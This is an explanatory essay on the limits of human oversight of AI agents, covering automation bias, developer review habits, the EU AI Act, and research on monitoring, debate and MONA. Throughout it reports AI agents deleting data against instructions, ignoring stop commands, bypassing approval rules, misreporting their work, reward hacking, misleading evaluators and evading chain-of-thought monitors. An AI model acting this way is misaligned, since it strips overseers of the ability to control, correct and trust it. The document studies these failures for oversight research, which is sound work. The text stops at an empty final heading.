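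In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that more staff would not solve. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and they must take over. People who rarely do a task themselves get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to recognise a mistake.

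Automation bias works faster than loss of skill, because people can accept a wrong answer the first time they see it. They are also more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, users can develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made the opposite mistake, overriding accurate outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much.

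A system's good record can weaken people's supervision of it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He died when the car drove under a lorry crossing the highway.

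These limits depend on design as well as on people. Sterz and colleagues also list cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. In one promising method, the machine offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses from it. On certain tasks, people and machines together made more accurate decisions when the person had to choose from the list.

### How developers review agents' work

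Most research on oversight uses artificial tasks or is theoretical, so there is little evidence about what overseers do in ordinary work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

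The developers wrote standing instructions in advance, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched agents in real time, partly because small jobs finished quickly. In the interviews they talked most about reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they had not written it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code before making a change as small as a font size. Each time an agent corrected something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed other parts.

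To cope, the developers used shortcuts. Many checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd. When they did not know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it looked right.

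Human reviewers' shortcuts are also heuristics, and they save time for the same reason that a machine's heuristics do. The most worrying is the reliance on tests. Some coding agents learn to pass tests without solving the problem, and a reviewer who also treats passing tests as proof of a solution will approve that code. Some of the developers recognised that their review depended on the quality of the tests.

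The developers didn't take shortcuts everywhere. One who worked on software that other teams relied on read and approved every line, while others let agents run freely on prototypes they meant to throw away. The study is limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews also can't show how many mistakes each shortcut let through, which is the figure needed for the fourth premise.

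### Two instructions that failed

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to freeze all changes and had written key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives from his database. According to Huang, citing Fortune, it also invented 4,000 user records and told him that the lost data could not be recovered, which was false. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

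In the case that Sheth and colleagues relayed, the agent that lost its instruction to ask before deleting emails was running on software called OpenClaw. Its user, a director of alignment research at Meta, noticed the deletions as they happened and repeatedly used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it continued. Wang and colleagues report that it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

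She had the knowledge, attention and motive to prevent the damage, but for those few minutes she lacked causal power because her stop command was only another message to the agent. Lemkin's freeze had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a ban typed into a prompt against other requests, but it could not have deleted the live database without access to it.

Even an approval requirement can fail if an agent has a person's privileges. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and bypassed that rule using elevated access inherited from an engineer. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon later tightened its review requirements.

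### Failures that people notice, and failures they miss

Wang and colleagues collected 695 such incidents from two public databases, including failures of chatbots as well as agents, and sorted them into 12 kinds. They also rated each incident by whether the user was involved in each of the system's contributions or mostly left it to work alone. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. For example, an undetected error might be an invented quotation in a report when a user was present throughout, or a faulty security check that ended up in more than 170 applications when an agent worked alone.

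In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The databases contain only reported failures, so Wang and colleagues do not treat the counts as estimates of how common each kind is. They also found that approval steps can fail because the agent skips them, the designers did not put one before the action that matters, or the person approves without looking.

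For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user did not expect. The model identified 4,367 such posts, containing 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The most common were continuing to run without making progress, at 15 per cent, and ignoring an explicit instruction, at 13 per cent. In another 10 per cent, the agent misreported what it had done.

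The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. Across the 23 categories, people rated failures they considered more serious as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures and excessive flattery among the most familiar. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and the survey recorded their impressions without measuring how often people miss failures.

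Neither collection can include a failure that nobody noticed, so both probably undercount the cases that would best support the fourth premise, and they can't show how many there are. People also don't recall failures reliably. When Mittal and colleagues asked the 73 users to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, which Lemkin and the Meta director had already tried.

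### Does overseeing agents wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities oversight requires, and that this damage may in turn affect the agents. A person who reviews an agent's work all day gets tired, loses practice and begins to approve too easily. If a company treats those approvals as evidence of success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. The next agent is then harder to check, and the cycle repeats.

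Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of flawed ones. An agent that learns from these approvals can raise a flawed plan's chance of approval by 75 percentage points by fixing it. If a tired reviewer still approves 95 per cent of sound plans but also approves 85 per cent of flawed ones, fixing the plan adds only 10 points. If a confident tone adds 15 points to a flawed plan's chance of approval, the agent gains more from sounding confident than from being right. This would be reward hacking, because the agent would be exploiting the tired reviewer's errors to win approval.

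The evidence is strongest at the start of this chain. Experiments have repeatedly found automation bias, though mostly with single outputs rather than long agent runs. Studies in several fields have linked prolonged use of AI to weaker skills and vigilance. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they were using AI, not supervising it. For people who oversee agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on interviews and first-hand accounts, including the developers' study, which shares an author with their paper.

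Companies train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by whether users approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in which approvals from tired people could lead to agents that are harder to oversee. Nobody has yet measured this effect, and the closest evidence is that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. It is also conjecture that agents might learn which failures a particular overseer will miss and hide their mistakes among them.

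The proposed remedies try to keep the overseer alert or to reduce the damage when she isn't. She could record her own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and ensure that the overseer doesn't benefit from approving. Agents could submit related actions in a single batch, and software could handle routine checks.

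Planting known errors in an agent's work is perhaps the most useful of these ideas, because a company could measure how many the overseer catches instead of guessing whether its oversight works. It could also compare approvals with an independent check of quality before using them in training, which would break the loop. But monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research for most of their list, but they have not tested it as a whole on people who oversee agents.

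### Objections

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also think that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The developers' experience gives the objection some support, since they had learned to divide up tasks and write better instructions, but they had also adapted by taking shortcuts.

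Others expect better tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they note that a tired person may not read an explanation properly, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. This is a strong objection to relying on longer logs and fuller explanations, but a much weaker one to permissions and automatic checks, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention. However, no remedy for tiredness would help with work too difficult for even a rested expert to judge.

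The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences will not reliably produce them if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. They add that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which leaves people less able to correct the models. That point also weakens their own argument about the feedback loop, because approvals from tired reviewers do less harm if training depends on them less.

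Fewer errors can get through with a more reliable agent, even if its overseer becomes complacent. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 actions and an alert overseer catches nine, so one gets through. A better agent makes only one error in 1,000 actions, but its overseer has grown complacent and catches half of its errors. On average, half an error gets through. The gain disappears if people respond by giving the better agent ten times as much to do, because it then makes 10 errors in 10,000 actions and five get through.

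## What overseers cannot judge, and methods meant to help them

An overseer who is rested, skilled and free of automation bias can still approve a bad decision if the information she has doesn't let her tell it from a good one. The work may look right when it is wrong, its results may come too late to correct anything, or she may be unable to read the system's reasons. Researchers have proposed several ways around these limits, but each still relies on a person to judge something.

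### Work that looks right

AI companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one rates highly. Since people sometimes approve wrong answers, the first model can raise its score by giving more correct answers or by giving more answers that only look correct.

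Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured which of these happened. They used two tasks with known correct results, so they could check the people's judgments as well as the models' work. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

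For the reading task, the researchers tried two training signals, one from careful human ratings of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they based the reward for programs on how they saw people check them. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests they had.

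They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of these evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
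|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

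The evaluators weren't careless. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model defended its wrong answers better. It invented authoritative-sounding statistics, and it no longer began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

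The training had not included those evaluators' tests. The model had apparently learned an unintended heuristic about what a quick human check would cover. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the training signal had caused the problem.

The researchers also tried to catch the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had scored 99.3 per cent, where chance is 50, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the models trained by RLHF.

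The two models had only about seven billion weights each and are now old. Three minutes is also a tight limit for a long passage, and a reader with an hour might do far better. But companies collect much of their feedback from untrained people who spend even less time on each answer, so the conditions were not unusually harsh.

More time doesn't help overseers if the evidence they need isn't in front of them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) mentions a report by the consultancy Deloitte that the Australian government published with an invented quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. The paper also cites an estimate that roughly one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

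An invented reference can have plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal. Someone who reads only the paper has to give the same verdict on a reference whether or not the cited work exists, so they will be wrong in one of the two cases. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for any monitor that sees only a system's own record. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

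People are limited here more by what they look at than by what they can understand. Anyone can look up a citation, and software can do it automatically. Checking a claim that a bridge design is safe or that a drug will work is harder, because the outside evidence that would settle it may not be available yet.

### Results that arrive too late

Sometimes the result would show clearly whether a decision was right, but it arrives after the system has made many more decisions in the same way. The number exposed is simply:

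decisions at risk = decisions per month × months until the result is known

If a bank's software approves 1,000 loans a month and a bad lending rule takes 18 months to show up in missed payments, the bank will have made 18,000 loans under that rule before it has evidence that the rule is bad. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem and built up six months of unsaleable stock.

The bank may also never learn some of the outcomes. If it refuses an applicant, it can't observe whether she would have repaid. An overseer who waited for the outcomes would learn a lot about bad approvals but very little about bad refusals. The bank could approve a few rejected applicants at random, but it would have to accept some losses.

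For an agent working through a long task, Li and colleagues suggest a way to decide how often to check. Let p be the chance that each unit of work is right, given that everything before it was. If the designers want at least a probability τ that a whole stretch between two checks contains no error, the longest stretch they can allow is:

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, that gives 13 units. A task of 100 units would need eight checks. If each check finds and fixes an error 99 per cent of the time, the chance that an error gets past at least one of them is at most 3.8 per cent.

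A single check at the end, also 99 per cent effective, would let an error through only about 1 per cent of the time, because there is only one check to fail. The case for checking along the way therefore depends on what happens in between. An error that someone fixes at unit 13 can't spoil the next 87, and a check before a deletion or a payment can prevent something that nobody could reverse later. (It is also doubtful that a person reviewing 100 units at once would catch 99 per cent of errors.)

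Using the formula requires a value for p, which developers can estimate only from work whose results they already know. This is fairly easy for code that they can check by running it. It is much harder for lending, medical treatment or public policy, where people want the formula because results are slow to arrive.

### Reasons that cannot be read

An overseer who can't judge the work and can't wait for its results might still inspect the reasons behind it. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before or while they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text offers a rare opportunity to catch misbehaviour early. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

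One proposal is to have an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that people can block the action or look more closely. This already works to some extent, since models have sometimes written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. They may reveal this because developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't score the reasoning, so training puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

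Korbak and colleagues also gave a more technical reason to expect useful information in the text. A transformer produces each piece of text by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. The result of a late layer can reach an early one only by becoming part of the text, which the model reads as it produces the next piece. If a model could do at most 50 dependent steps of reasoning in one pass, it would have to write intermediate results into the text at least three times to complete a plan with 200 such steps.

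A model therefore needs the chain of thought on hard tasks. It may still write out its reasoning on easier ones, but it doesn't need to, and this tendency can change.

The argument shows only that some information has to be in the text. People may not be able to understand that information, and it may leave out the incriminating part. The argument also applies only to harm that takes a lot of reasoning. Planning a break-in may take hundreds of steps, but an agent that already has access to a live database can delete it with almost none.

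The opportunity is also easy to lose. If developers do much more reinforcement learning based only on results, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English, since nothing rewards the model for keeping it readable. If they reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, it may become a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Even training on the final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

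Korbak and colleagues advised developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor might go back to an earlier version. The researchers stopped short of recommending that developers show the chain of thought to the public. That would let users report problems, but it would also give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look safe. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed measuring monitorability by asking a capable language model to score how legible the chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

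In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra's model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

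OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

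This is reassuring only if the flags don't depend much on the chain of thought. A model that writes down less incriminating reasoning will get fewer flags from any monitor that reads it, even if its behaviour hasn't improved. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges as a limit on its own safety results.

Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can send information through some layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. This directly weakens the technical argument, since a model that can loop has less need to put intermediate steps into text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly about the precedent for other companies, not that the design had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who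 now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### What a model can put into words

Even a completely honest model could report only what it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how much a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

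While a model works, each layer holds its current state as a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change to that list would affect the final layer, and so the words the model would go on to produce. They averaged this over a thousand prompts and many positions in the text:

J = average of (change in final state ÷ small change in current state)

The researchers used J, a table of changes known in mathematics as a Jacobian, to find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of numbers that generally makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model is ready to output, even if it never outputs them.

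In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "rugby".

They then split the model's full internal pattern for each of many concepts into a part that the lens could describe and a remainder. The part the lens could describe accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but it had much more effect on the model's reports than the remainder did. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept's pattern put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled up to the same strength, did so in only 5 per cent.

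The 6 per cent is a share of variance, which measures how much of the numerical pattern each part accounts for, not the share of its thoughts that a model can report. A small part of the pattern can have a large effect. But a model clearly uses some information that it isn't ready to report. When the researchers had it continue a passage set in the past, it kept to the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the events took place.

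Anthropic reported that when its researchers blocked the part of Claude's processing that the model can report on, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. If that is right, asking a model about its learned heuristics may work worst for the most routine ones, because the model is least able to describe rules it applies automatically. This would help explain why another Claude model incorrectly described how it did arithmetic.

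Deliberate planning may be easier to detect. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". None of this appeared in the model's output, so a monitor reading only the text would have missed it. The lens also showed the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model trained to write malicious code.

That is a good reason to develop such tools, but the researchers who ran the last test already knew what they had trained the model to do. The lens can directly show only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Someone also has to interpret the list of words, because "trick" could appear in a model that is planning a deception, spotting one or writing about a magician.

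### Debate

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran it like this:

1. The researchers take a question with a known answer and assign opposite sides to two language models.
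2. The first model argues for its side.
3. The second has read that argument and can attack it as well as making its own case.
4. They continue for three rounds, with every earlier argument visible to both.
5. The judge, another language model, reads the transcript and picks a winner. If the question is about a text, the judge never sees that text.

The hope is that judging a narrow dispute is easier than working out the whole answer. Suppose the question is whether the captain in a long story knew about a leak. One debater quotes him saying "she's taking on water". The other replies that he says it two days after the ship sailed. The judge now has to decide about only one line of the story. Rewarding debaters for winning gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including invented evidence of the kind that fooled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

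Earlier experiments, as Engels and colleagues summarise them, found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate. Engels and colleagues wanted to know what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If O is the overseer's rating and S is the rating of the system it oversees, the overseer's chance of winning is:

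P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about one contest in eleven.

The researchers distinguished a model's rating at one task from its general ability, for which they used Chatbot Arena scores. They assumed that all models below some minimum general ability are equally bad at the task, that the rating then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and that beyond some point extra ability makes no difference. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is better at other things. The slope of the line shows how much general ability helps, and can differ between the overseer and the system.

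They fitted these lines to four contests between language models: debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. Mafia is a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a fault in a program and another looked for it. In Wargames, one model played an AI trying to escape from a company while another tried to stop it.

| Contest | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
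|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both, the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is by far the highest of the four, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other three contests, a player who acted at random would almost never win. Success generally falls as the gap widens, and in debate it falls towards 50 per cent.

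These figures already include an attempt to improve the odds. Engels and colleagues use what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a weak overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which then checks the next, and so on, so that the weak overseer doesn't have to check a much stronger system directly. Every check must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the separate chances.

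Suppose that overseers have a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able, and that every point of general ability is worth one point to either side. If the system is 400 points more able, that advantage disappears and a single check succeeds half the time. Splitting the gap into two checks of 200 points each leaves overseers a 200-point advantage in each, so each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four checks, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time. Adding checks therefore helps only up to a point, and where the system has the advantage at equal ability, a single check appears to be best.

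The trends in the main debate experiment are more encouraging than the percentages. More capable debaters did not mislead the judge more often, and more capable judges were right more often. A better judge could therefore keep up with better debaters. This works if the judge is an AI system that developers can improve, but a human judge stays about the same as the debaters get stronger. Results also varied between sets of questions, and on one set neither the debaters' ability nor the judge's made much difference.

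All the overseers in these contests were language models, so the percentages are not estimates for people. The percentages also come from fitted lines. The models acted deceptively because the researchers told them to, and real systems might also undermine a debate in ways that the experiment did not test and that a more attentive judge would not fix. Two advanced debaters could cooperate to deceive the judge, or the false side of a question could be easier to argue.

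### Rewarding steps instead of results

A different method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains agents only on plans that people can follow (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action looks harmless and pays off only because of a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it credits each action with everything that follows from it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's opinion, given in advance, of how useful it will be:

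ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, with nothing extra for thoroughness, and another for code that passed. Suppose simple tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but code for the simple ones earns 1.0 and code for the thorough ones earns 0.6. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.9 for simple tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards simple tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the first reward alone, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing simpler tests.

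The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and then wrote poor code. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, although both models received the same kinds of feedback.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

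Under ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but it made better decisions than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably when she ought to get the loan, and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

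A person reading those summaries one at a time would have had little chance of noticing. It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one of the boxes and then scored twice, while the MONA agent pushed one box in and stopped.

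MONA works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a forecast. They let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and scored the result. The hidden signals returned, because the model could now earn approval by influencing the copy.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to show overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an AI's action. This should help against flattery, because raters could see the results of pleasant but bad advice. But if the reward depends on outcomes, an agent can gain by shaping them. When results arrive late, overseers therefore face a difficult choice between ignoring outcomes, which leaves them with less information, and rewarding outcomes, which can mean rewarding a scheme.

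MONA can reduce performance because it keeps an agent from learning any plan that overseers don't understand, whether harmful or brilliant. AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because human experts did not see its value in advance. In the grid world, a MONA agent could also fail when the overseer's forecasts were poor, though letting it look a few steps ahead often restored good behaviour without leading it to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they prefer more monitoring. They intend it for systems whose plans humans can't understand.

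MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent could win approval for a step by flattering the overseer or misdescribing the step. MONA removes only one incentive to scheme, so developers also have to avoid teaching the model to scheme in some other way. The language-model experiments had two steps each, far fewer than an agent would take over days of work.

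### What each method leaves for a person to judge

All of these methods reduce what an overseer has to understand, but they leave her with different tasks.

| Method | What she must still judge | How that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rating finished answers | Whether the answer is right | A wrong answer is more persuasive |
| Consulting an outside source | Which claims need checking, and against what | The deciding fact isn't known yet |
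| Monitoring the chain of thought | Whether the text shows harmful intent | The important reasoning isn't in the text |
| Debate | Which side has the better argument | The false side is easier to argue, or the debaters cooperate |
| Nested oversight | Whether the first, weakest system is trustworthy | Any later link fails |
| MONA | Whether the next step is sensible | A bad step looks sensible, or a good one looks strange |

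MONA and debate could work together, since a debate might help an overseer decide whether a step is sensible, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight. But MONA still trains a model on approval, which Wen and colleagues found can make wrong answers more convincing. Approving steps is safer than approving finished answers only if people can judge steps better. They often can, because steps are smaller, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can accurately evaluate.

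Monitoring requires less expertise from the overseer, who can be suspicious of a model that writes about deceiving its scorer without understanding the task. At Hugging Face, the agents openly acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so an alert reader could have recognised the problem without expertise in hacking. But this works only for misconduct that the model itself represents as misconduct, and a model that follows a bad lending rule in good faith would have nothing incriminating to write down.

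The hardest case for all of these methods is a rule that looks sensible at every step, leaves no suspicious reasoning and causes harm that takes years to appear. A debater might point out the danger, but the judge could not check the warning because the outcome that would settle the matter would not exist yet. MONA training would reinforce the rule because the overseer would approve of it.

That case doesn't show that oversight is generally hopeless, because people can check the results of much of the work they give to AI within minutes. In some other cases, they can slow a system down or divide its work until they can follow it. The fourth premise is strongest where they can't do this, or where doing so would mean giving up too much of the speed and skill that made the system worth using.

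## Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers have often responded to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. The best-known example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. If overseers can't reliably catch a system's departures in time, as the fourth premise holds, such a law may protect people less than it appears to. But it could also help overseers do their job, for instance by making companies build a working stop button.

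### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas of use, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one. Companies originally had to comply for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed this to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems is now 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. There is therefore no evidence yet of how the duties work in practice.

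The Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it professionally. If a software company sells a bank a program for scoring loan applicants, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A business can also become a provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

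Under Article 14, as the European Commission publishes it, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees the system must be able to:

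- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The last phrase matters for agents because stopping one in the middle of a task can do harm. An agent moving records from one database to another could lose them if someone stops it after it has deleted the originals but before it has saved the copies.

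Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, since a close lookalike would tend to fool both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a wrong match in those areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

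Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The bank in the example would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

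### What the text leaves open

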